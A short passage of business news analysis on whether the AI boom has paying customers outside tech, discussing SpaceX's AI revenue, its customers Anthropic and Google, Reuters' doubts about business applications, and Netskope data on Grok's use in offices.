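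Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI boom needs paying customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX does not identify its customers' industries, but its two publicly known large customers, Anthropic and Google, are technology companies that make competing models. SpaceX's growth has so far come mainly from infrastructure, a market it valued at about a tenth of the one for business applications. Reuters' doubts were about those applications, and the revenue figures don't settle them. The latest independent data on Grok's use in offices appear to be those Netskope gave Reuters in May, before SpaceX bought Cursor or released Grok 4.7.
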